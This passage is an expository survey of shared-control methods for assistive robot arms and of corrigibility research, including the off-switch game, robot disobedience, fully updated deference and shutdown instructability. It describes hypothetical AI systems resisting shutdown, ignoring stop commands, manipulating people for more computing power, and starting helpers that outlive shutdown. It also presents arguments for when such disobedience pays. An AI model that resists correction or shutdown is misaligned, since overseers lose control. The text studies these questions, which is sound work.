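Designers often let α rise with the robot's confidence. This saves effort when the robot guesses correctly, but when it guesses wrong, the person loses the veto when they need it. For example, suppose the arm has a prior of 0.95 for cup A, and α is the difference between the probabilities of the two cups. A user who wants B pushes fully right, and the sensor reads "right". The probability of A falls to 0.83, so α is 0.65 and the arm moves left at 0.3 of full speed. After a second "right" reading, the probability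 of A is 0.54, so α is 0.09 and the arm moves right at 0.83 of full speed.

The arm that fetched the more probable cup needed a third reading before it changed direction. With blending, the user regains the veto once the odds on A fall below 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Each reading divides the odds by four, so blending saves the user at most one reading.

The person regains the veto only if pushing lowers the robot's confidence, which may not happen if the person's goal is missing from the robot's list. Some methods also infer the goal from the arm's path instead of the person's inputs. Javdani and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop once the robot starts helping. The robot moves the arm towards A, the movement counts as evidence for A, and the robot's confidence in A rises. To avoid the loop, they update the probabilities only on the person's inputs.

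A rule that ties confidence to distance can trap the person in a similar way. In the blend that Javdani and colleagues used for comparison, confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If α equals this confidence and the robot's plan runs at the person's top speed, then once the arm is within D/2 of cup A, the person can no longer push it away, even if they were only passing the cup on the way to something else.

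A designer could secure the veto by capping α just below 0.5. But the arm would then move at less than half its planned speed whenever the person let go of the joystick, which matters a lot to someone who can't push for long.

Averaging can also go wrong when the person and the robot both have good plans. If the person steers left around a vase while the robot plans to pass it on the right, an equal blend of the two sends the robot straight into the vase. Javdani and colleagues describe this as one of the two main drawbacks of blending. The other is that the robot gives no help until it is fairly sure of a single goal.

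### Helping before the goal is clear

Some movements help whatever the person wants. If both cups stand at the far end of the table, moving the arm forward brings it closer to either. Javdani and colleagues built their method on this observation. For each goal g, the robot computes a cost-to-go, which is the total cost, roughly the time, of reaching g from the present state x. It then repeats these steps 50 times a second:

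1. It observes the person's input, u.
2. It updates the probability p(g) of each goal from that input.
3. For each assisting action a and each goal, it computes Q_g(x, u, a), the cost of taking the action now plus the cost-to-go afterwards.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost, Σ p(g) Q_g(x, u, a).
5. It carries out the person's input and its own action together.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent must act without knowing something important, here the goal. Nobody can solve such a problem exactly for continuous motion in the time available. Hindsight optimization approximates the solution by finding the best policy for each goal as if the robot knew that goal, then averaging the costs. An exact solution would instead find the one policy that does best on average over the uncertain goals. This average never exceeds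 the true cost, since knowing the goal can only help.

Like the robots that learn from pushes, this robot never acts just to find something out, because it averages in the same way. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable for joystick control because the person keeps supplying information anyway. In their experiments, they simplify further by having the robot compute each cost as if the person were about to let go and leave it to finish alone.

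The arm adds the person's action and the robot's instead of averaging them, which changes when the person can veto the robot. For example, if the arm is midway between cup A on the left and cup B on the right, and the person and the robot are each limited to a speed of 1, the robot's pull to the right is p(B) − p(A). If A has a probability of 0.8, the pull is −0.6, and a full push to the right still moves the arm right at 0.4. A blend with α at 0.6 would move it left at 0.2. If the probability of A reaches 1, the push and the pull cancel and the arm stands still. The robot can overpower a full push only if the designer lets the assistance exceed the joystick's top speed.

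### What happened when people used it

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method, hindsight optimization, with blending on an easy task. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Hindsight optimization was faster and needed less joystick movement, but people felt more in control with blending. These differences were all statistically significant. People also tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One participant, who had become faster with hindsight optimization, still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

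Recordings of the joystick help explain the split. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was taking a route they would not have chosen. The first group broke the method's assumption that people steer as though the robot weren't helping. When such a user stops pushing because the arm is going the right way, the robot learns nothing, because its probabilities don't change without input.

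The second study used a commercial assistive arm and a harder task, lining up a fork over one of three bites of food. The joystick had only two directions of movement and the arm had six, so people had to switch between three modes to control them all. The analysis covered 22 people without disabilities, who made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. They said beforehand which bite they wanted, except under full autonomy.

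| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Hindsight optimization did significantly better than direct control and blending |
| Time | Full autonomy was fastest and hindsight optimization second; blending and direct control were slower and did not differ significantly |
| Joystick movement | It fell significantly with each step towards autonomy |
| Felt control | It fell significantly with each step towards autonomy |
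| Ranking | People placed hindsight optimization significantly above blending; no other difference was significant |

On average, people ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, although it did worse than full autonomy on every objective measure. The difference in the rankings was not significant, but the comments suggest a reason for it. One participant found full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

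That complaint also shows a weakness in the success rate. Under full autonomy the robot picked the bite, so success meant only that it speared something. If its choice was unrelated to what the person wanted, they would have got the right bite about a third of the time. The success rate therefore overstates how well full autonomy served anyone with a preference.

Blending probably did badly because it gave so little help. For 69% of the time, its predictor's confidence was too low for it to assist. People waited an average of 29.4 seconds for the first assistance, by which time people using hindsight optimization would usually have finished the task (18.5 seconds on average). The hard part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. People may also have felt more in control with blending because it was close to direct control for most of the attempt.

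With hindsight optimization, the camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrong, and when users tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place. This happened because of how the cost function sets the robot's pull towards a target. The pull is at full strength far from the target, but within a set distance it weakens in proportion to the distance left. Javdani and colleagues designed it this way so that people could adjust the final position. But when someone moves the fork away from the supposed target, the pull grows again, like the spring in impedance control, so a correction lasts only while the person keeps pushing. Some users managed to correct the fork, which may be why the success rate was slightly, though not significantly, higher than under full autonomy. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such corrections and reduce its assistance.

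They also applied the method to a robot with its own body and its own job. While a person tied ribbons round four boxes, the robot stamped them, and it had to avoid whichever box the person was working on. One version of the robot committed to a box once it was at least 50% sure which one the person would work on next, and then stopped checking. Another used hindsight optimization and could change course at any moment. Of the 26 people in the analysis, eight had a collision with the committed robot and none with the responsive one. The whole job took longer with the responsive robot, however, averaging 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6.

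### Following the person unless it costs too much

Another arbitration rule avoids the collision with the vase by never averaging. The robot rates each possible action, keeps those that are nearly as good as the best one, and takes the one closest to the person's input. Passing the vase on either side rates well and hitting it rates badly, so if the person steers left, the robot passes it on the left. Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a rule of this kind in 2018.

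The designer chooses how much worse than the best action the robot will accept. Suppose the value of fetching a cup is the probability that the person wants it, and the robot accepts any action worth at least 80% of the best. With an even prior and no readings yet, both cups are worth 0.5, so the person's push alone decides where the arm goes. If the prior for cup A is 0.95 instead, one reading of "right" leaves A worth 0.83 and B worth 0.17. B is then worth 21% of A, so the arm goes to A however hard the person pushes. After a second "right", B is worth 84% of A, and the arm follows the person's push to B.

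In this example the person gets the veto back after the same number of readings as with blending, but they learn less while they wait. A blended arm slows down when someone pushes against it, but an arm that follows this rule can continue at full speed until B becomes acceptable, so the person has no sign that pushing is having an effect.

Whether the person can reach an unexpected goal depends on what the robot's ratings penalize or reward. If the robot lowers an action's rating only for collisions and spills, the person can steer to a cup C that nobody told the robot about, or to an empty patch of table. If it raises the rating for approaching a listed cup, moving toward C gets a low rating and the robot steers away from C.

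### Splitting the dimensions of motion

The person and the robot can also each fully control different parts of the motion. Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining In-distribution States*, call this partitioned control. In the cup example, the person might control sideways motion while a policy controls height, reach and the gripper. The robot's guess about the cup then couldn't override the person's sideways push. But the person couldn't override the policy's control of the rest, for example to stop the gripper from closing.

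Hagenow and colleagues found ten papers that divide control like this. In some, the robot controls the camera view while the person moves the arm. In others, the robot keeps a tool aligned or drives the vehicle that carries the arm. This leaves the person with fewer things to control. Partitioned control can also let people do things the designer never planned. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of someone whose robot can carry a cup of coffee across a room. She wants to water her flowers, so she has it carry water along the flower bed while she turns its wrist to pour.

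The policy may never have encountered a tilted cup. If it learned by trial and error, with penalties for spilling, it will have learned little about how to behave during a long, deliberate spill. The person still controls the wrist completely, but the rest of the arm may stop doing what they relied on it to do.

Sheidlower and colleagues propose to show the policy a more familiar situation. Their method, IODA, works as follows:

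1. The robot stores the states that occurred while the person watched it do its normal task.
2. A detector checks whether the present state is unlike all of these.
3. If it is, the robot finds the stored state closest to the present one.
4. The policy chooses its part of the motion as if the robot were in that stored state, while the person's part goes through unchanged.

With the cup tilted, the policy therefore receives a state in which the cup is upright, and keeps travelling along the flower bed.

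Eighteen people tried this with small beads instead of water. They had to pour as evenly as possible into five containers while the arm travelled past. The experimenters compared IODA with the unaltered policy and with a version that halted the arm while it was spilling. IODA left the smallest shortfall in the containers. Its advantage was very clear over the unaltered policy and more modest over the halting version. The unaltered policy tended to move away from the flower bed as soon as people turned the wrist. IODA also matched people's expectations best, and people whose expectations the robot met tended to pour better.

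Five of the eighteen worked out how to exploit the unaltered policy. They waited until the cup had nearly reached the end of the flower bed and then turned the wrist, so that the arm's unwanted movement carried the cup back over the containers. As with the swapped joystick, people can control a robot that moves in unwanted ways once they understand it, but most of those who worked this out needed nearly the whole one-minute trial.

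IODA has a drawback that could not show up in this task, because everyone wanted to spill. If someone turns the wrist by accident while the robot is carrying hot coffee, IODA will keep moving the cup as though it were upright. The version that halts would be better for that person. The robot has to treat the tilt as either a mistake or an instruction, and the state of the cup is the same in both cases.

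### Steering a generative policy

Many newer robots learn from recordings of people doing tasks. From these demonstrations, a generative policy learns a range of plausible movements and samples one each time it acts, so it may go to cup A one time and cup B the next. The user ordinarily can't influence which. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ways for a person to steer such a policy while it runs, without retraining it. The person clicks on a point in a camera image, sketches a path, or moves the arm by hand.

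The simplest way to use a click or a sketch is to generate a batch of plans and choose the one that Fits the input best. This keeps every movement within what the policy has learned, but it fails if no plan in the batch is close to what the person wants. In a simulated maze, this method had no effect on a policy that produced nearly the same plan every time.

Other methods act while the policy forms its plan. A diffusion policy starts with a random path and removes the randomness in small steps until a plausible movement remains. Guided diffusion also corrects the path towards the person's input at each step. Wang and colleagues explain that guided diffusion approximates a sum of two distributions, one for plausible movements and one for movements that match the input. Their preferred method, stochastic sampling, repeats the correction several times at each level of randomness, which comes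 closer to the product of the two.

Suppose the policy, left alone, goes to cup A 60% of the time and cup B 40%, and never to the bare table. The person clicks near B but slightly off it, giving weights of 0.1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.4 to the bare table. Averaging the two sets of numbers gives the robot a 20% chance of grasping at the bare table. Multiplying them and normalizing the results reduces that chance to zero and gives B a 77% chance.

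In the maze, stochastic sampling followed people's sketches more closely than guided diffusion did, and 1% of its paths hit a wall, compared with 6% for guided diffusion. Wang and colleagues then tested steering in a toy kitchen, on a real robot arm that had learned to put a bowl in a microwave or a sink. A person watched the arm begin one action and tried to make it switch to another.

| Steering | Robot did the action the person wanted | Robot completed a valid action | Both |
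|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion (weak setting) | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Moving the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Moving the arm by hand had the most influence on what the robot attempted but often left it in a position its training hadn't covered. Two thirds of the attempts at the right action then failed. The tilted cup caused the same problem. The person had more control over the movement but less over the outcome, and the robot succeeded slightly less often than with no steering.

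A block-stacking experiment suggests a way to reduce the conflict. When the researchers guided every diffusion step, the robot went for the block the person wanted in 86% of attempts but picked up or placed a block successfully in only 15%. When they switched the guidance off for the second half of the steps, the figures were 83% and 84%. The early steps fix the broad direction of a movement and the later ones fill in the detail, so the person could choose the block while the policy worked out how to grasp it.

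Wang and colleagues did not run a user study, so the percentages don't show how well ordinary users would steer or whether they would feel in control. The method also limits people to what the demonstrations contain. Moving a sketch to the nearest learned path is useful when the sketch passes through a wall, but when a person wants something sensible that nobody demonstrated, it takes the robot away from what they wanted.

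### A larger vocabulary of commands

Other work lets people give the policy more kinds of commands. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands, but robot recordings usually come with only one short label per task, such as "put the carrot in the pot". In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used other AI models to expand about 38,000 such labels into nearly two million commands. A command may describe a stage of the task, a direction of movement, a point in the image or a path for the gripper.

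The main aim was to let a second AI model direct the robot, but in one test a person did so. The operator could interrupt with a new command once two seconds had passed since the last one. The operator completed nearly 100% of the tasks when every kind of command was available, and did worse in every category when limited to task labels. Pointing and tracing worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the robot could pick up an object without recognizing its name. Directions worked best for tasks that depended on where objects were in relation to one another.

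A wider range of commands can make a robot's mistakes easier to correct. In one case, a robot that was supposed to fetch a hammer kept reaching for a toy vegetable. When the AI model directing it had only task-stage commands, the model recognized the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. When the model could also give directions, it could move the gripper right and up to the hammer's handle. The extra commands reduce aliasing, since different wishes no longer have to share a command.

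Chen and colleagues present the near-perfect result as an upper limit on what the commands can achieve. The operator served as an ideal director, and the test did not measure how much work this took. The robot's training also affects how it interprets directions. When told to "move left", it heads for an object on the left instead of simply moving left. That usually helps, but a person who wanted the gripper over an empty part of the table might have to word the command differently.

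### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Can the person veto a motion? | Can they reach a goal the robot did not foresee? | How much effort does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear blending | Yes, while the robot's weight is below 0.5 (at equal speeds) | Yes, while the robot is unsure; not once it is confident of a wrong goal | Much at first, less once the robot is confident |
| Hindsight optimization | Yes, if the joystick's top speed exceeds the assistance | Only by pushing against the pull of the listed goals | Little for listed goals |
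| Nearest acceptable action | Only in favour of actions the robot rates nearly as highly as its best | Yes, if the ratings cover only safety; seldom, if they reward listed goals | Continuous steering, with less need for precision |
| Partitioned control | Completely in the person's own dimensions, not at all in the others | Yes, if the policy still behaves as expected | Continuous steering in a few dimensions |
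| Steering a generative policy | Often, but without a guarantee | Only if it is close to something in the demonstrations | A click, sketch or command, and close watching |

For the two-cup arm, partitioned control gives the person the strongest veto, because a sideways push is enough to decide which cup the arm reaches. Someone who can push only briefly might do better with hindsight optimization and a limit on the assistance, because the arm would keep moving forward between pushes. If the person will often want things nobody anticipated, a designer has reason to choose ratings that cover only safety, even though the robot will then help less with the common goals.

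The evidence for choosing between the rules is thin. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the rest had a median of ten participants. Tasks and measures differ so much that results are hard to compare across papers. The survey sorts the papers by their main benefit to the person: 111 improve the quality of the person's input, 43 reduce the amount of input, 31 save time, and 10 let one person direct several robots. A system could provide any of these benefits and still bring people something they didn't choose, as the autonomous fork did.

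Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether the effort a rule requires changes what people ask for. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that if a robot is very good at making coffee and terrible at making tea, its user might settle for coffee more often. The user would still have a veto and could get tea with extra effort. But if the robot learned its prior from the user's choices, it would assign coffee a higher probability, and if the blend's α rose with the robot's confidence, getting tea would take even more effort the next time.

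## Keeping the person able to stop and correct the robot

A person can veto a robot's actions with a joystick only while the robot gives the joystick enough weight. To stop a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing, the person needs a control that works whatever the robot has inferred. The obvious choice is an off switch. For an arm bolted to a table, a switch that cuts power to the motors is usually enough. A more capable robot might disable the switch, stay out of reach, or talk the person out of pressing it. Corrigibility researchers look for designs that give the robot no reason to do these things.

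A robot could resist shutdown without any instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cite Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a robot takes its goal for granted and expects that someone may press its off switch, it is more likely to achieve the goal if it disables the switch.

### The off-switch game

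Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a single decision. The robot has a plan, such as fetching cup A, that is worth U to the person. U may be negative. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U. It has three choices:

- Act without consulting the person, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Announce the plan and wait. This yields U if the person allows the plan and 0 if they switch the robot off.

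Suppose the person is rational, meaning they allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so waiting is at least as good as either on average. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because it avoids some of the harm acting would cause and keeps some of the benefit switching off would lose. The person's decision gives the robot information without the robot giving anything up, and such information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

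People make mistakes, though. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability p. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 6 − 10p, because each mistake either misses a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. The robot therefore waits if p is below 0.4.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The robot waits if p is below |
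|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10p | 0.40 |
| 0.83 | 6.6 | 8.3 − 10p | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10p | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours its plan waits only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The second row describes the arm with a prior of 0.95 for cup A after one reading of "right". If the arm estimates that the stop button is as unreliable as the joystick, which is wrong one time in five, it will not wait for anyone to press the button.

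An overconfident robot therefore tolerates less human error. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being good, the robot puts that chance at 95%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot acts and earns 2 on average, although waiting would have earned 5. Underestimating the harm has a similar effect. If the harm from a bad plan is 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, but it will wait only if it knows the true harm.

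The person's decision must also depend on what the plan is worth. If they tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth 1 in the first row, half as much as acting. Soares and colleagues had studied a version in which the chance of a press did not depend on U. The best they could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices:

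Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U. The second is what it would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. With a perfectly rational person and a mean of 2, Δ is about 3.1 if the standard deviation σ is 10, but only about 0.008 if σ is 1. A robot that is nearly certain has almost nothing to gain from waiting, so even a small chance of human error can make waiting a net loss.

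Sometimes a robot should not wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as doubtful as possible. Extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it propose worse plans, and the loss grew with the number of plans available.

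### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that learns what the person wants from a series of orders and can disobey any of them. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value the robot produces compared with one that always obeys.

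"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot never does worse than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person is rational. Suppose someone always wants cup B but pushes the joystick the wrong way one time in five. An obedient arm brings B 80% of the time. After enough pushes, a learning arm ignores the slips and brings B almost every time. It then obeys only 80% of orders, but brings the right cup about 20 percentage points more often than the obedient arm. In simulations, obedience fell in this way as the robot learned. The robot eventually gained the largest advantage with the people who made the most mistakes, but this took longer because it learned less from each of their orders.

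The theorem assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct and that the person's preferences never change. A robot that remembers old pushes, as in the earlier examples, serves people badly when they change their minds.

How the robot learns also affects how often it obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot picks whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues show that no other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences is more obedient to the first order. After one reading of "right", a maximum-likelihood arm goes to B, but a Bayesian arm with a prior of 0.95 for A still goes to A. The maximum-likelihood robot also makes the same choices if its designer misjudges how noisy the person is. With the cups, it follows the majority of the readings as long as it assumes that pushes are right more often than not.

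The drawback is that the robot acts on more of people's mistakes, as the even-prior arm did. Milli and colleagues still think the tradeoff may be worthwhile, because a method that works best with a perfect model can do badly with a flawed one.

Of the flaws studied, the most harmful is a missing feature in the robot's model of what people want. Suppose a robot assumes that people want either as much tea as possible or as little as possible. It can't represent a preference for half a cup, so it will never obey an order for half a cup. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient robot.

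Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards richer models. A rich model makes a robot less likely to reject a sensible order, but Bobu and colleagues warned that it can also make a misunderstanding harder to detect.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect missing features. During the trial, the robot obeys every order and checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. If the model often fails this easy test, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the robots that had missing features and did not make the others worse.

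### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this test and the off-switch theorem both depend on too many parts of the robot being right. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a person and a robot both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The off-switch game is one example.

Carey tests the idea with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and scores the −50 as +54. This robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

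The faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the average is negative however well the person plays. A shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the robot's code forces it to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. The person then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

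Forcing a robot to obey a shutdown command fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to avoid them. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes every robot seek shutdown, including those that work properly. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. In a simple version, small differences in reward determine whether the robot avoids the shutdown button. It leaves the button alone if avoiding it would bring slightly less reward, but avoids it if it could put the button's parts to some slightly better use.

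The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues has a similar weakness. Suppose an arm's software records "stop" and "slow down" as the same command. During the trial period, the software perfectly predicts the choices it records, but afterward the arm slows down whenever someone tells it to stop.

Defenders of the CIRL approach can reply that any safety mechanism fails if someone builds it badly. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work but wants that part to be as small as possible. The theorem needs an accurate prior, an accurate list of possible preferences and an accurate model of human error. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and a robot that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks designers could probably describe such a robot within the CIRL framework. I expect the incentives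 to matter less for a kitchen arm, which can't rewire its own power supply, than for software that can copy itself to another machine.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot benefits from waiting because it may learn something, so its incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more certain. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over it between Russell's research group at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives the example of an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, unsure only which colour that is.

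The same can happen with the cups. Suppose someone wants cup C, which stands directly behind A and is missing from the arm's list. They push left ten times, which raises the odds on A over B from even to about a million to one. As the arm closes on A, they press stop. If the arm counts the press as evidence that is wrong 5% of the time, the odds fall only to about 55,000 to one, and the arm treats the press as a mistake. The person would have to press five times in a row to bring the odds on A below even.

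If the robot has learned correctly, letting it ignore some presses of the off switch is harmless, since it ignores only those that really are mistakes. If it has learned incorrectly, the designers needed to fix how it learns anyway, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers tried to do that and failed.

A more practical reply is to keep the robot from becoming so certain. Situational confidence can do this, though not when C lies directly behind A. Designers could also set a minimum level of doubt for the robot. With the payoffs in the table, an arm that always assumes at least a 10% chance that it has misunderstood will wait for anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. If the arm is right 99% of the time, this minimum makes it underconfident, and it will sometimes accept a mistaken stop that it had good reason to ignore.

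### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The basic game also assumes the person can judge the plan at least as well as the robot. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person can have a reason not to wait for that person's decision.

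In their main example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
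|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. They do best to refuse on version 1.0, where running it would lose 1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run old code immediately and wait only with new code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and allows on 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so the assistant does better by sometimes acting on its own, even though this occasionally runs old code on a new computer.

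Garber and colleagues prove that a robot loses nothing by always waiting if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. If the robot knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the robot waits when it has one type of code and runs the other type immediately.

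This happens because waiting is a signal. If the assistant waits only when it has new code, a person who knows its policy can tell which code it has. Giving either side more information changes which combinations of choices are possible, and the best new combination may involve less waiting. The effect does not depend entirely on signals, since Garber and colleagues find similar results for a person who draws no conclusions from the robot's decision to wait. Giving such a person more information can even reduce the value that the two achieve together, so the robot might have a reason to keep the person less informed.

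Letting the robot tell the person what it knows can solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could allow exactly the two good combinations and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average, so the assistant could always wait. But this works in general only if the robot can communicate everything relevant. If it has a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

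The arrangement in which the robot waits less produces the most value by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that a person could still object to it because the payoffs may not capture everything they care about. Someone might accept a lower average payoff in return for deciding what runs on their own computer. The examples show that value and deference can conflict, but not how often they do in practice.

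### Repeated decisions, costly answers and several robots

Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on the assumption that giving feedback loses the person nothing. In the table, waiting for a perfect person gains the robot 4 when it is 60% sure of its plan but only 0.5 when it is 95% sure. So if an interruption loses the person even slightly more than 0.5, a twentieth of what the right cup is worth, the robot that is 95% sure should act without asking.

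Human error is a bigger problem with longer plans. Suppose a person misjudges 1% of single steps and has to judge every step correctly to judge a whole plan. They will misjudge about 10% of ten-step plans, which is too many for a robot that is already 95% sure of its plan to defer to them. The robot could ask about each step instead, but it would then interrupt the person ten times.

Repeated decisions give a robot another reason to stay on. Suppose a robot arm is due to make 100 deliveries, and the person switches it off as it sets out with cup A on the first. If this were the only delivery, the arm would infer that the person prefers nothing to A, and it would have no reason to resist. With 99 deliveries left, it may infer that the person would want cup B next time. It would then do better by standing still and offering B later than by shutting down. One remedy is a "not that" button alongside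 the off switch. If the person could have rejected only A but chose shutdown instead, the robot has evidence that they don't want its other plans either.

These failures differ in severity. An arm that stands still when someone tells it to shut down has disobeyed, but it hasn't carried out the plan they objected to. An arm that skips the question to save the person trouble may carry out a plan they would have objected to.

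The incentives become harder to predict with several robots. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two robots that can each choose one of two actions or ask a person to choose for them. They call the system corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both robots to ask. In an equilibrium, neither robot can do better by changing only its own choice.

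If each robot's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, both robots ask for supervision under some combinations of human reliability and uncertainty about the task. If the robots also consider it possible that they are in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on the other player, then in part of the range a robot becomes more inclined to ask as the person becomes less rational. In the model, an irrational person always picks the option that is worst for the robot in question, which is a harsh assumption about human error. Even so, the result suggests that a designer can't take frequent requests for supervision as a sign that the robots value the person's judgement.

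### Shutdown instructability

The off-switch game asks when a robot would choose to wait. Carey and Everitt ask instead how a robot has to behave for shutdown to protect the person, whatever the robot's motives. They call a robot shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the robot stops, and so does any other machine it has set to work.
- Vigilance: the robot leaves the person informed and free enough to ask for shutdown whenever, on what they know, continuing would be worse than stopping.
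- Caution: stopping the robot never leaves the person below a neutral level of value on average.

They write obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request for shutdown and S = 0 means the robot has shut down. The "do" means that the robot must shut down even if the request comes in circumstances where the person would never have made it. A weaker version covers only requests the person would actually make.

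Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that, on average, having the robot leaves the person no worse off. A vigilant person asks the robot to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient robot does so. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the robot had always stopped, and caution ensures that stopping itself leaves the person no worse off.

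A robot that acts without caution could make itself dangerous to shut off. If an arm is holding a pan of boiling water over someone's lap, a person who is paying attention won't cut its power, however badly it has behaved. The arm would have avoided shutdown without disobeying or deceiving anyone.

The definition has the advantage that testers can apply it to a robot's behaviour without knowing what goes on inside the robot. But it doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm. The definition also requires constant supervision, and whether a robot meets it depends on who is supervising. A robot that meets it with an attentive engineer may not meet it with the engineer's tired parent.

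Designing a robot that meets the conditions is difficult. Carey and Everitt show that a robot with utility indifference plans as though no shutdown request will come, so it may build helpers that don't shut down. With an improved version, causal indifference, the robot plans both for getting a request and for not getting one, but ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore has a reason to prepare for shutdown but not to keep the person informed.

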